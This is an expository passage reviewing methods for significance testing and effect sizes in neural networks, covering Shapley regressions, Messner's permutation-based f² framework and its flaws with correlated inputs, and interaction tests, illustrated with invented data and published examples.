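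Results for individuals are attractive in social research because an influence may exist only in part of the population. They can be misleading at turning points, though. A person with exactly average hours has a slope of zero, so the method would detect no influence for her, even though one unit more or less would lower her well-being by 1, as the forward effect shows.

### Work since 2024

Most of the newest papers base their p-values on something other than derivatives. *Minimal Sufficient Representations for Self-interpretable Deep Neural Networks* (2026) returns to weights, in a form that avoids the ambiguity of the weights in an ordinary network. Its model first reduces the inputs to a few weighted sums and passes only these to the deep part. A chi-square test then tests jointly whether an input's weights are zero in all the sums. For the invented data, two sums would be enough, one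 for income and one for hours.

*Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* (2026) instead measures how the output changes when the researcher alters an input, and it describes model-agnostic tests of this kind as increasingly popular. Horel and Giesecke later developed one that masks an input in cases not used to train the network.

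## Regressing the outcome on Shapley values

The tests on squared slopes give each input a p-value but no direction. In 2019 Andreas Joseph, an economist at the Bank of England, proposed a method that gives every input a coefficient, a p-value, a sign and a size in one table. He splits each prediction of a trained model into contributions from the inputs, called Shapley values, and runs an ordinary linear regression of the outcome on these contributions. The procedure is model-agnostic, meaning it needs only the model's predictions.

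### Splitting a prediction

Lloyd Shapley devised his value in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied it to predictions in 2010, treating the model's inputs as the players.

Suppose a network predicts medical bills from smoking and body mass index, and its average prediction is $13,000. It predicts $32,000 for a smoker whose body mass index is unknown, $15,000 for a person with a high index whose smoking status is unknown, and $42,000 for a smoker with a high index. For the smoker with a high index, adding smoking first raises the prediction by $19,000 (from $13,000 to $32,000), and adding it after body mass index raises it by $27,000 (from $15,000 to $42,000). The Shapley value of smoking for this person is the average of the two increases, $23,000. For body mass index the increases are $2,000 and $10,000, so its Shapley value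 is $6,000. The two Shapley values add up to $29,000, the difference between this person's prediction and the average.

With more inputs, the rule is the same:

Shapley value of an input = average, over all orders of adding the inputs, of (prediction after adding it − prediction before)

Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies all four of these conditions. The contributions must add up to the total, inputs that always add the same amount must get the same value, an input that never adds anything must get zero, and the values for a sum of two games must be the sums of the values for each.

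A network can't make a prediction with an input missing, so the software fills the gap with values from other people in the data and averages the resulting predictions. Ten inputs have 1,024 possible subsets, and the number doubles with each additional input, so the software usually uses a sample of them. Joseph considers the amount of computation the main drawback of his method.

In the invented data, the average well-being is −1, because hours² averages 1. If a network has learned the true function, a person's income contributes 2 × income, hours contribute 1 − hours², and schooling contributes nothing. For the person with income 1 and hours 1.5, the contributions of income and hours are 2 and −1.25. Adding them to the average gives the prediction, −1 + 2 − 1.25 = −0.25.

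### From contributions to a regression table

In *Shapley regressions* (2019), Joseph trains the model on one part of the data and computes the Shapley values for the other part, the test data. He then fits this equation to the test data:

outcome = constant + β₁ × contribution of input 1 + β₂ × contribution of input 2 + … + error

If the network has learned an input's influence correctly, a one-unit difference between people in the input's contribution goes with a one-unit difference in the outcome, so the coefficient is 1. If the input has no influence, whatever the network learned about it is noise, and the coefficient is 0. With unlimited data, these are the only two possible values. In a real sample, a coefficient above 1 means that the network understates the input's effect, and a coefficient below 1 means that it overstates the effect.

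The null hypothesis is that the coefficient is zero or negative. The test is one-sided because the sign of each contribution already reflects the direction of the effect. If income lowered well-being, its contribution would be negative for rich people, and the coefficient would still be 1. A negative coefficient means that the network has learned the relationship in the wrong direction.

For a linear regression, the procedure reproduces the significance of each input in the original table. The slope for age in the insurance data was 0.257 with a standard error of 0.012, so the contribution of age is 0.257 × (age − average age). Regressing the bills on the contributions in the same data gives age a coefficient of 1 with a standard error of 0.047, so the coefficient is still about 21 times its standard error. An irrelevant input in a linear regression also gets a coefficient of exactly 1, but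 with a very large standard error. Joseph therefore calls a contribution robust only if its coefficient is both significantly above zero and close to 1, for example between 0.9 and 1.1.

Joseph adds the Shapley share coefficient to measure how much an input matters, which the regression coefficient doesn't do. For each person, the researcher divides the absolute value of the input's contribution by the sum of the absolute values of all contributions, and then averages these shares over people. The sign of the result comes from a separate linear regression of the outcome on the inputs.

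Suppose a network has learned the true function except for a stray schooling slope of 0.05. With 1,000 test cases from version one of the invented data, the table would look like this:

| | Income | Hours | Schooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned contribution | 2 × income | 1 − hours² | 0.05 × schooling |
| Expected coefficient | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Standard error | 0.03 | 0.04 | 1.3 |
| Share of the contributions | 58% | 40% | 2% |
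| Sign | + | + or −, by chance | + or −, by chance |

The coefficients and p-values are right for all three inputs, including hours, which the linear regression missed. The sign for hours is meaningless, because the slope in the linear regression differs from zero only because of sampling error. Like Garson's shares, the shares of the contributions always add up to 100 percent and are not shares of variance.

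### What the inference requires

The researcher must compute the contributions on cases held out of training. The theory also assumes that the network would approach the true function as the training data grew, that the data include every input that matters, and that the observations are independent.

Joseph's last requirement is that the test data be small relative to the training data when the network's error shrinks more slowly than that of a regression coefficient as cases are added, which is often so. Otherwise the regression is precise enough to detect the network's remaining errors and rejects a coefficient of 1, even though the network is converging to the truth. In one of Joseph's simulations, the network's error shrank with roughly the fourth root of the number of training cases, so his formula would allow only 100 test cases for 10,000 training cases. This limit is needed for testing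 whether a coefficient equals 1, but not for testing whether it equals zero.

A coefficient near 1 also applies only to the people in the regression. The first four-unit network for the invented data learned a tent instead of the arch in hours. Its hours contribution gets a coefficient of 1.00 over the whole population, but 0.44 among people within one unit of average hours and 1.65 among everyone else. Under Joseph's theorem, the researcher can therefore trust the learned curve everywhere only if the coefficient is 1 in every region of the data.

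### Simulations and economic data

Joseph first tried the method on formulas with squares and products of three independent inputs, using 100 to 10,000 cases. A neural network and a support vector machine, another flexible type of model, recovered most of the true coefficients to within 10 percent at most sample sizes. A random forest needed far more data for the weakest term. But the standard deviation of the noise was only a tenth of the outcome's, so a perfect model would have had an R² of about 0.99, far higher than is possible with survey data. All three inputs also affected the outcome, so the simulation couldn't show how often the test finds an effect that doesn't exist.

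The latest version of the paper, *From interpretability to inference* (December 2024), adds a simulation with extra terms that are not in the true formula. The confidence intervals for these extra terms always included zero, and the coefficients of the three real terms approached 1. Separating the real terms from the extra ones took between a few hundred and a thousand cases. The inputs were again independent and the noise was low.

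In his main application, Joseph (2019) modelled unemployment, inflation and GDP growth in Britain and the United States from the values of ten quarterly series one year earlier. He warns that the set-up is unsuitable for forecasting. He standardized the series over the whole period and drew the training quarters at random, so the models used information from after the quarters they predicted. The network's typical error for unemployment was 0.52 standard deviations in the United States and 0.65 in Britain, compared with 0.82 and 0.74 for a linear regression. In the British table, GDP growth has a share of −0.207 and a coefficient of 0.98, so about a fifth of the network's contributions come from GDP growth, and higher growth goes with lower unemployment a year later. Seven of the ten inputs were significant at the 5 percent level, against five in the linear regression. Of the seven, only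 GDP growth and the previous change in unemployment were also robust. Joseph concluded that none of his models had learned an unbiased picture of the economy, probably because there were too few data.

Joseph's paper is in the Bank of England's staff working paper series, which is for research in progress. Buckmann and Joseph (2022) applied the method in *An interpretable machine learning workflow with an application to economic forecasting*, and the *International Journal of Central Banking* published a version in October 2023. They predicted changes in American unemployment for 359 months between 1990 and 2019. The best model, which combined many small decision trees, had an average error of 0.559 percentage points, against 0.589 for a neural network and 0.648 for an ordinary linear regression.

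Their table for the best model looks much like a regression table. Industrial production has a coefficient of 1.13 and a share of −0.217, and the S&P 500 stock index has 0.94 and −0.191, all with p-values below 0.001. The row for the past change in unemployment shows the problem with the sign. Its share is +0.175, also highly significant, but the model learned an arch-shaped curve, in which a further rise in unemployment is less likely after a large past rise than after a small one. The plus sign doesn't show this, so readers need Buckmann and Joseph's plot of the curve as much as the table.

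### Whose influence the p-value tests

The p-value tests the hypothesis that the contribution *this model* learned has no positive relation to the outcome, but social scientists usually want to know whether the input matters in the population. If the network fails to learn the arch, its hours contribution is noise and will be insignificant, even though hours account for a fifth of the variance. Joseph acknowledges that an insignificant coefficient can mean either that the input is irrelevant or that the model has learned it badly.

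His reanalysis of an experiment shows how much this matters. The experimenters gave 1,066 people either a plain-text summary of a Bank of England policy announcement or one with graphics and everyday examples, and then tested their understanding. The average score was 2.53 out of 7 for the plain text and 3.80 for the illustrated version. Joseph estimated the effect with seven machine learning models and got between 1.19 and 1.40 points, close to the 1.33 from a linear regression. He then tested whether the effect depended on age. The p-value was below 0.01 for two of the models, 0.15 for the neural network and 0.47 for a kind of random forest. In the two models with p-values below 0.01, the benefit of the illustrated summary increased with age up to 60 or 70. But their coefficients were 2.8 and 5.0, so Joseph trusts the shape of the curve but not its height.

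The ordinary p-value in the second regression also treats the trained model as fixed. In the 2024 version, Joseph retrains the model many times on resampled data to see how much the contributions vary. This takes a lot of computation because each retrained model needs its own Shapley values.

### Credit for a correlated input

In version two of the invented data, income and schooling have a correlation of 0.9. Schooling's Shapley value depends on what the network learned and on how the software fills in missing inputs. The usual software draws the missing values from the whole sample, as if the inputs were independent. Other software, such as *shapr* (2025), takes the correlation into account. When income is missing, it predicts well-being using the income typical of people with the same schooling.

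| | Network that splits income's slope, missing values from the whole sample | Network with the true function, missing values guessed from the known inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of income | 1 × income | 2 × income − 0.9 × schooling |
| Contribution of schooling | 1 × schooling | 0.9 × schooling |
| Expected coefficient for income | 2 | 1 |
| Expected coefficient for schooling | 0 | 1 |
| Samples in which schooling is significant | 5 in 100 | nearly all |

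In the first column, the regression corrects the network by doubling the contribution of income and rejecting that of schooling, although schooling still gets a share of about 30 percent, the same as income. In the second column, the table is wrong even though the network is perfect. With 1,000 test cases, the coefficient of schooling is 1 with a standard error of about 0.10, which would be strong evidence of a real influence by Joseph's criteria.

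Joseph's original paper assumes that the inputs are independent. He checked this on the economic data by comparing the two ways of filling in missing values for a random forest, and none of the shares differed significantly. But those series were only weakly correlated, and measures of social position in a survey are often more strongly correlated. The first column is not fully reliable either, because if the network has learned the shape of income's influence imperfectly, schooling can account for the part it missed and test as significant.

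The best-known criticism of Shapley values here concerns a related measure, which divides a model's accuracy, rather than a prediction, among the inputs. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, show that such a Shapley value is a weighted average of the accuracy lost by leaving the input out, over every subset of the other inputs. In version two, schooling alone accounts for 3.24 of the variance in well-being and adds nothing once the model has income, so its Shapley value is 1.62, the average of 3.24 and zero. Income gets 2.38. Schooling, which has no influence, thus receives 16 percent of the variance in well-being, and income receives only 24 percent.

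Verdinelli and Wasserman also object to the conditions behind the measure. They see no reason why importance should depend on all subsets of the inputs, most of which make poor models, or why it should add up when inputs interact. They write that a Shapley value of 7.2 has no clear meaning, whereas the accuracy lost without an input does. Estimating the values accurately can require refitting the model thousands of times. They don't offer a perfect substitute, because measures that remove the effect of correlation need predictions for combinations of inputs that rarely occur in the data.

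Verdinelli and Wasserman quote an opposing argument from Williamson and Feng (2020), who point out that when two inputs are near-duplicates and both predict the outcome, leaving out either one does not reduce accuracy. A measure of lost accuracy therefore gives both zero, while Shapley values give both the same positive credit. Verdinelli and Wasserman accept this but doubt that it solves the problem. The disagreement is partly about the estimand. Williamson and Feng's measure suits a researcher who wants to know which survey questions carry information about well-being. A regression coefficient measures the influence of schooling at a given income. That influence is zero in the invented data, so for that estimand, crediting schooling is an error. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) is closer to Verdinelli and Wasserman's position in practice. It concentrates on measures that take less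 computation and are easier to test, and keeps Shapley values only as a benchmark.

### Recent work

Joseph's regression differs from the rankings and curves that most of the studies in Liu and Yu's review drew from Shapley values, and from several methods with similar names. Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression*, train a model to produce the Shapley values itself and add them up to get the prediction, so they don't have to be computed afterwards. An older "Shapley value regression", from 2001, deals with correlated inputs in a linear regression. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) covers inference about the Shapley values themselves, with no second regression.

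In economics, Buckmann and Potjagailo, in *Infusing economically motivated structure into machine learning methods*, group the inputs into blocks so that each block's contribution to the prediction is visible. Before training, they also constrain some inputs to move the prediction only in the direction economic theory expects. This structure lets them separate the parts of inflation that come from supply and from demand. The signs of the constrained inputs are dependable, but only because the model assumes them, so the data cannot reverse them.

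## Cohen's f² for a neural network: Messner's framework

Regression tables do not use Joseph's shares of the contributions as an effect size. Messner, who teaches international business at the University of South Carolina, set out to get direction, significance and effect size from one trained network, with the effect size expressed as Cohen's f². He released a preprint in February 2023, and *Applied Soft Computing* published the journal version, *From black box to clear box*, in October. The method is model-agnostic, and he presents it as hypothesis testing "in the full sense of classic inferential statistics".

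### Shuffling one input

Cohen's f² for income requires the R² of a model without income. Messner uses permutation importance instead of retraining the network without that input, because training takes a lot of computation and each run starts from different random weights. Permutation importance is the loss of accuracy when a researcher shuffles one input's values among cases without changing the trained model. Breiman introduced the idea in 2001 for random forests.

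The researcher computes the network's mean squared error. Then she shuffles the income column, so that each person keeps her own hours and schooling but gets somebody else's income, and has the network predict again. She does this many times (Messner suggests 50) and averages the errors. Cohen's formula then reduces to

raw f² of an input = (squared error after shuffling it − squared error before) ÷ squared error before

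Suppose a network has learned the true function of the invented data. Its squared error is 4, the variance of the noise. Shuffling income replaces 2 × income with 2 × another person's income, and the difference has a variance of 8. The error rises from 4 to 12, which gives a raw f² of 2.0. Shuffling hours raises the error by 4, for a raw f² of 1.0. Both are twice the correct values, which are 1.00 and 0.50.

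Shuffling causes the doubling. A model without income would treat everyone as having the average income, so its error would be one person's distance from that average. The shuffled network's error is the difference between two people's incomes, which has twice the variance. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, prove this for linear regression, where shuffling raises the expected loss by twice the squared coefficient times the input's sum of squares. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, prove a similar result for any model that predicts perfectly. If the inputs are independent, the increase is twice the output variance that remains when all the other inputs are fixed.

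Messner does not use the factor of two. He writes that shuffling probably overstates an effect and estimates by how much from the network's own behavior. The researcher shuffles all the inputs at once, which shows how bad the predictions become when they contain no information, and computes

adjustment factor = f² of the whole model ÷ raw f² with all inputs shuffled

She then multiplies each raw f² by this factor. In version one of the invented data, the calculation goes as follows.

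| | Income | Hours | Schooling | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error before shuffling | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Squared error after shuffling | 12 | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| Raw f² | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Adjusted f² (factor 0.5) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

The adjusted values are exactly right. The factor is always one half when the inputs are independent and the network has learned the true function, even if that function includes interactions. An imperfect network gets a different factor. For example, if it has also learned a spurious pattern in schooling with a variance of 1, its squared error on new cases is 5, the factor drops to 0.42, and the adjusted value for income is 0.67.

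### A curve for the direction

An f² has no sign, so Messner uses accumulated local effects curves for the direction. Apley (2016) proposed them in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* to replace two older kinds of curve. A partial dependence plot sets everybody's schooling to the same value, averages the predictions and repeats this for other values. In version two of the invented data, where income and schooling correlate at 0.9, many of those predictions are for rich people with almost no schooling, who hardly exist in the training data. A marginal plot averages the predictions only for people who have a given level of schooling. Those with more schooling also have higher incomes, so the curve would rise with a slope of 1.8 although schooling has no influence.

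An accumulated local effects curve avoids both problems by moving each person only a short way. The researcher cuts the input's range into intervals and computes for each one

change in an interval = average over the people in it of (prediction with the input at the interval's upper end − prediction with it at the lower end)

The curve's value at any point is the sum of the changes up to that point, shifted so that the curve's average is zero. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), which describes a rule-based prediction method, uses 20 intervals with boundaries at quantiles, so each interval contains about the same number of people.

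With interval boundaries at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the changes for hours are +3, +1, −1 and −3. Adding these up from zero gives 0, 3, 4, 3, 0, which is the arch. If the network has learned the true function, every change for schooling is zero, so its curve is flat even in version two.

Messner then applies two standard tools for trends to the points of the curve. The Mann-Kendall test compares every point with every later one:

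S = (number of pairs in which the later point is higher) − (number in which it is lower)

If there is no trend, S should be close to zero, and a p-value can be computed from S using a known formula for its variance. The five points for hours form ten pairs. Four pairs rise, four fall and two are level, so S is 0. The Theil-Sen estimator is the median of the slopes between the points in each pair, so a few outliers hardly affect it. For hours, this median is also 0.

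The test assumes that the points are independent, but neighboring points on a curve resemble each other, which produces false positives. Messner therefore uses a version by Hamed and Rao that enlarges the variance of S to allow for correlation between points up to three places apart. He also quotes a caution from water-quality research that the test is "best viewed as exploratory".

Messner gives a table of template sentences for reporting results. If the Mann-Kendall p-value is at most 0.05, the researcher reports a monotonic effect, meaning one that keeps the same direction, and the sign of the Theil-Sen slope gives that direction. Otherwise the researcher reports an effect that is "not monotonic" and can look for the turning point in the curve. Cohen's thresholds determine whether the effect is called trivial, small, medium or large. With the true function, income has a large positive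 monotonic effect and hours a large effect that is not monotonic. Both descriptions are correct, and the one for hours is better than the arbitrary plus or minus in Joseph's table.

But a p-value above 0.05 in this table means that the input has no consistent direction, which is not what it means in a regression. The framework has no p-value for the hypothesis that an input has no influence at all.

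### Coulomb's law

Messner's first example is Coulomb's law, the physics formula for the force between two electric charges. The force grows with each charge and falls with the square of the distance between them and with permittivity, a measure of how much the surrounding material weakens the force. He generated about 125,000 cases without noise, trained a network with three hidden layers of 50 units, and then ran the framework on 10,000 of them.

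| Input | f² | Direction | Theil-Sen slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| First charge | 8.2 | increasing | 0.0074 |
| Second charge | 8.1 | increasing | 0.0078 |
| Distance | 9.6 | decreasing | −0.0061 |
| Permittivity | 23.2 | decreasing | −0.0043 |

Every p-value is below 0.001, and all four directions are right. The two charges play identical roles in the formula and get nearly identical effect sizes, which is a good sign.

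The sizes are hard to interpret. Since these data contain no noise, the unexplained variance in the denominator of f² is all the network's own error. Raising the network's R² from about 0.965 to 0.99 would cut that variance from about 3.5% to 1% and make every f² about 3.5 times as large. The four values also add up to 49, more than the whole model's f² of about 28, because the formula multiplies its inputs and each input's f² includes the full effect of its interactions with the others.

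Since Messner knew the formula, he could have retrained the network leaving out one input at a time and compared the results with the adjusted f², but the preprint doesn't include this comparison. The example also can't show what happens to an irrelevant input, because all four inputs influence the force.

### Well-being in Germany

The second example, which is much closer to ordinary social science, uses 25,700 responses from Germany to the European Social Survey. Messner measured each person's subjective well-being by averaging their answers to two questions, on life satisfaction and happiness. The network had 159 inputs, covering values, opinions and personal circumstances, and four hidden layers of 500 units each. Its R² was 0.527. He chose four inputs that earlier research had linked to happiness (income, education, health and trust in other people) and predicted that each would be positively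 associated with well-being.

| Input | f² | Cohen's label | Theil-Sen slope | p-values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (reverse scored) | 0.116 | small | −0.0066 | below 0.001 |
| Health (reverse scored) | 0.079 | small | −0.0058 | below 0.001 |
| Trust in others | 0.006 | trivial | 0.0001 | below 0.001 |
| Years of education | 0.004 | trivial | −0.0015 | below 0.001 |

Income and health are reverse scored, so a high number means difficulty managing on the household's income or very bad health. Their negative slopes therefore support the hypotheses. The income question asks how people feel about their income, which is close to asking about well-being. The f² for income corresponds to 5.5 percent of the variance in well-being, and the f² for education to 0.2 percent.

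The education variable counts the years of education a person has completed, so a negative slope means that people with more education have lower predicted well-being. This contradicts the second hypothesis, that more education goes with higher well-being. The preprint describes the effect as negative, monotonic and statistically significant, but in the same sentence counts it as support for that hypothesis. This is an easy mistake to make because two of the other three inputs are coded in reverse. The abstract of Messner's journal version mentions the social survey but gives no result for education.

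Messner rightly adds that an effect this small has no practical relevance. But a framework for testing hypotheses about direction should get such cases right, and here it gives supposedly strong evidence (p below 0.001) for the wrong sign.

The curve behind this slope may not describe many people either. It extends from 4 standard deviations below the average education to 9 above. If its points are evenly spaced, as the axis suggests, about 70 percent of them are more than 2 standard deviations from the average, where a survey has few respondents. The Mann-Kendall test and the Theil-Sen slope give these points the same weight as points in the middle, so a few people with extremely long educations could have determined the slope's sign.

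### Correlated inputs

In version two of the invented data, income's unique contribution is an f² of only 0.19. But if the network has learned the true function, shuffling income still raises the error from 4 to 12, the factor is still 0.5, and income still gets an f² of 1.0. That value would be right in a population where income and schooling were unrelated, but here it is more than five times Cohen's f², which Messner wants to reproduce.

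A network that splits the slope between income and schooling gives a different wrong answer. With the columns shuffled separately, its factor is 0.59 and schooling gets an f² of 0.25, which is a medium effect by Cohen's thresholds even though schooling has no influence.

| Version two | Income | Hours | Schooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique contribution under the true function | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0 |
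| Adjusted f², network with the true function | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Adjusted f², network that splits income's slope | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Shuffling only the unpredictable part, true function | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Shuffling only the unpredictable part, split slope | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0 |

These calculations assume that the network stays linear for combinations of inputs it has never seen, where a real network's predictions could take any value. After a shuffle in version two, a third of the people have an income more than three standard deviations (of 0.44 each) from what is typical for their schooling, compared with 3 in 1,000 in the real data. The error after shuffling therefore depends heavily on predictions for people who don't exist. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, argue against permutation importance and similar methods for this reason.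 The first version of the paper, by Hooker and Mentch, gives the example of a model that includes gender and pregnancy. Shuffling pregnancy to measure its importance would require predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

Hooker and Mentch also tested the argument in a simulation with ten inputs and 2,000 cases. The outcome was a weighted sum of the inputs. The first five had the same coefficient, and only the first two were correlated, at 0.9. Random forests and neural networks with 20 hidden units both ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above an input whose coefficient was 20 percent larger. Linear regression ranked the five about equally, because the true relationship was linear and the fitted line therefore still held where there were no data. The distortion was worse in small samples.

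In another simulation they used two inputs with a correlation of 0.9, only one of which influenced the outcome. A random forest learned to ignore the irrelevant input where there were data. In the corners of the input space without data, its predictions depended on both inputs, so shuffling the irrelevant one made the predictions worse.

Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-input simulation and computed what each input's importance should be if the correlation is respected. For each of the two correlated inputs, it falls from 0.167 without correlation to 0.033 with a correlation of 0.9. The importance measured by shuffling the neural network's inputs stayed near 0.167. Extrapolation probably did not cause this gap, because the network had an R² of about 0.99 on new cases and did not rank the pair too high. Ordinary shuffling does not measure an input's unique contribution, even when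 the network is nearly perfect.

Extrapolation can also have very large effects. They fitted a linear regression with all pairwise products of the inputs to 506 records of house values around Boston. Shuffling a zoning variable raised the squared error by about 220, while the variance of the house values was only 84. When they kept the shuffled values plausible, the increase was 0.72. Their neural network for the same data was affected much less, but ordinary shuffling still made access to highways look about four times as important as restricted shuffling did.

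Their remedy is to shuffle only the part of an input that the other inputs cannot predict. In version two, income is 0.9 × schooling plus a remainder with a variance of 0.19. The researcher estimates this relationship, shuffles the remainders among people and adds them back, so everyone gets an income that is plausible for their schooling. The error then rises by 1.52, which gives a raw f² of 0.38, and halving that gives the correct 0.19. Shuffling schooling in the same way does not raise the error, even for the network that split the slope, because the new schooling values relate to income and well-being exactly as the old ones did. Borgonovo and colleagues first convert each input to a normal distribution, which prevents impossible values such as negative years of schooling.

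This repair would fit easily into Messner's framework, but it requires an additional model for every input, and its results are only as good as those models. It also can't credit income with its full effect if the network doesn't, as the last row of the table shows. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) reports that measures based on ordinary shuffling often disagree drastically with those that respect the correlations, and that both kinds have serious shortcomings. Measures taken from accumulated local effects curves don't resolve the problem either. Of the two that Borgonovo and colleagues tried, one was far from the true values, and the other gave the correlated pair the same importance as the independent inputs.

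Messner acknowledges that he does not deal with correlated inputs or inputs that work in combination. He notes that a network can learn how its inputs resemble each other and still predict well. That is true, but it is still difficult to divide the credit for those predictions among correlated inputs, as the table does.

### Training cases in the calculation

Messner computes f² on the training and test cases together because Cohen's R² refers to the population, not a sample. But a network's R² on its own training cases overstates the population value, so this argument supports leaving the training cases out.

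Overfitting also gives irrelevant inputs a positive f², as with schooling in the earlier example. The network fitted a chance pattern in schooling that lowers its error on the training cases, so shuffling schooling raises that error. On new cases, shuffling schooling does not change the error on average if the inputs are independent.

The German survey network had about 832,000 weights for 25,700 respondents. Messner took several precautions against overfitting, including a small penalty on large weights and only ten passes through the data, so the inflation could be modest. The preprint reports a single R², for 10,000 respondents drawn from the whole data set, so readers can't tell how much of the 0.527 would carry over to new people.

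*Interaction Difference Hypothesis Test for Prediction Models* (Welchowski and Edelmann, 2024) recommends using test data to measure how an input affects prediction accuracy. Anyone using Messner's framework can easily make this change.

### A p-value that ignores the number of people

A deeper problem with the test of direction is that the researcher chooses the number of observations, which are the points on the curve.

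Take ten points on any curve that rises steadily. All 45 pairs rise, so S is 45. If there were no trend, S would have a standard deviation of 11.2, and the test statistic is therefore

z = (45 − 1) ÷ 11.2 = 3.9

The p-value is below 0.001. It would be the same with 50 respondents or 50,000, and with a slope of 2 or 0.0002, because the test uses only the order of the points. In the invented data, a network with a stray slope of 0.05 on schooling therefore gives schooling a significant positive effect with p below 0.001, just like income. Messner's table would describe it as a trivial effect that is monotonic, positive and statistically significant. Trust gets the same description in the German survey, and a reader cannot tell from the output whether trust has a small real influence or none. All eight inputs in the two examples have p below 0.001 on both tests.

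The correction for neighboring points helps only a little. With ten points, it can at most halve z, to about 2.0, which is still significant at the 5 percent level. More points make the result more extreme, and the slopes in the preprint suggest that its curves have about 100. A slope of −0.0066 fits the plot well as a change per step on a curve with 100 steps. As a change per standard deviation of income, it would be invisible, because the vertical axis covers a whole unit. (Readers would have to convert these slopes before comparing them with regression coefficients.) For a steadily rising curve with 100 points, z is 14.7, and even the largest possible correction leaves it at 5.7.

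The p-value for the Theil-Sen slope has the same weakness. Messner gets it from a bootstrap confidence interval by resampling the points of the curve. This shows how much the points differ from each other, but not how much the curve would change with another sample of people or another random start.

A significant result also does not guarantee that the effect is monotonic, because the Mann-Kendall test detects an overall tendency, which a curve can have even if it changes direction. Suppose the sample contains more people with very short hours than with very long ones, so that the arch for hours peaks at the 62nd of 100 evenly spaced points. The p-value is about 0.02 even with the largest correction, so the framework would report a monotonic positive effect, although well-being falls over more than a third of the range.

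In an overview of methods, Messner also warns that interpreting an accumulated local effects curve across intervals is not permissible, because each interval averages over different people. If the effect of income depends on schooling and the two are positively correlated, the left end of the curve shows the effect for people with little schooling and the right end the effect for people with a lot. The whole curve may therefore not describe how any one person's well-being changes with income. Yet the Mann-Kendall test and the Theil-Sen estimator mostly compare points from different intervals.

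Messner writes that the conversion from the curve to a p-value needs further investigation. The natural fix is to bootstrap, training a new network on each resample. Okoli (2023), in *Statistical inference using machine learning and classical techniques*, takes this approach to compute confidence intervals for accumulated local effects, and adds measures of a variable's overall effect. He lists reliability in small data sets as one of the main challenges. If 95 percent of the resampled curves for schooling rose, a researcher would have reasonable evidence of a direction, but if half of them rose, the p-value of 0.001 for a single curve would mean nothing. However, Messner chose shuffling to avoid repeated training.

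### Models that barely predict

When a network predicts worse than the average outcome would, its R² is negative. The overall f² is then negative too, the factor usually takes the same sign, and an input whose shuffling worsens the predictions gets a negative effect size. Messner calls this situation rare and says that testing an input in such a model is pointless anyway.

It may be less rare in surveys than he expects, since the models that Cantrell and colleagues selected had a median R² of 0.03. At that level, small errors in R² change the adjustment a lot. If a network's R² on new cases is 0.03 and its predictions have a tenth of the outcome's variance, the factor is 0.23. If the R² is 0.01 in another set of test cases, the factor is 0.09, and every effect size shrinks by more than half without any change in the network. He also cautions that the adjusted f² may not equal the value from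 training without the input. He found Cohen's thresholds reasonable on the data he tried but asks for more evidence.

### Testing for combinations of inputs

Welchowski and Edelmann cite Messner's journal article among earlier work on explaining the effects of inputs, and provide a test he left out, for whether inputs interact. They compare the trained model's predictions with those of a simplified version in which the chosen input's effect is a separate curve added to the effect of the other inputs. They build the simplified version from partial dependence functions, without any retraining. If the input does not interact with the others, the two sets of predictions have the same variance.

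If a model predicts the product of two independent inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1, both separate curves are flat. The simplified predictions then have a variance of 0 and the full ones a variance of 1, so the whole effect comes from the combination of the inputs. In the invented data, the difference is 0 because the effects of income and hours add up.

To get a p-value, they use the fact that the difference between two variances equals a covariance:

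variance of A − variance of B = covariance of (A + B) and (A − B)

A covariance is an average over cases, and averages over many independent test cases follow a normal distribution, so a z-test applies. This test does depend on the number of people. The test cases must be separate from the training data, and the theory requires the test set to be small relative to the training set, a requirement similar to Joseph's for Shapley regressions.

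In simulations with linear models, five inputs and 100 to 300 cases, the false positive rate stayed near 5 percent even when the inputs had correlations of 0.75. With little or no correlation, 200 cases were enough to detect real combinations about 80 percent of the time, but the test lost power at higher correlations. In random forests modeled on credit records, it needed 200 to 400 cases for the same power, and correlated inputs caused slightly too many false positives as the sample grew. With 1,000 cases and a single real combination, about a quarter of the samples gave a statistic of zero or less once there were 20 to 30 inputs. This is more worrying for survey research than the effects of correlation, because Messner's survey network has 159 inputs.

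They also applied the test to the Boston housing data with boosted trees. The p-value for the hypothesis that no inputs combine was 0.011, and six inputs were significant when tested individually. Allowing these six to combine reduced the squared error on test data by 5.5 percent, with a p-value of 0.016. Readers therefore get both a significance test and an effect size in terms of accuracy, as a regression table would give them for a product term.

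Welchowski and Edelmann considered accumulated local effects but decided against them. These curves avoid predictions for combinations of input values that no real person has, but when correlated inputs interact, the curves attribute part of the interaction to the inputs' separate effects. Partial dependence avoids this misattribution but relies on predictions for unrealistic combinations, so a researcher has to choose which error is more acceptable.

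### Tests on the model's predictions

Stat-XAI, the framework in *Explaining Black-Box Models Through Statistical Inference*, is simpler than Messner's. It uses standard statistical tests of the relation between each input and the model's predictions for held-out cases. It uses a correlation or a one-variable regression when both are numerical, an analysis of variance when the input is categorical and the prediction numerical, and a chi-square test when both are categorical. Each test has a familiar effect size, such as R² or η² (the share of the predictions' variance that the categories account for). Stat-XAI takes a tiny fraction of the time needed to compute Shapley values.

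The paper tests the method on six artificial data sets, each with 10,000 loan applicants. Some inputs, such as credit history, determined the score, and others, such as zip code, were distractors. The paper reports that the method filters out spurious inputs. However, the formulas that generated the data make the distractors independent of the inputs that matter, and each numerical input has a linear effect before a final S-curve is applied.

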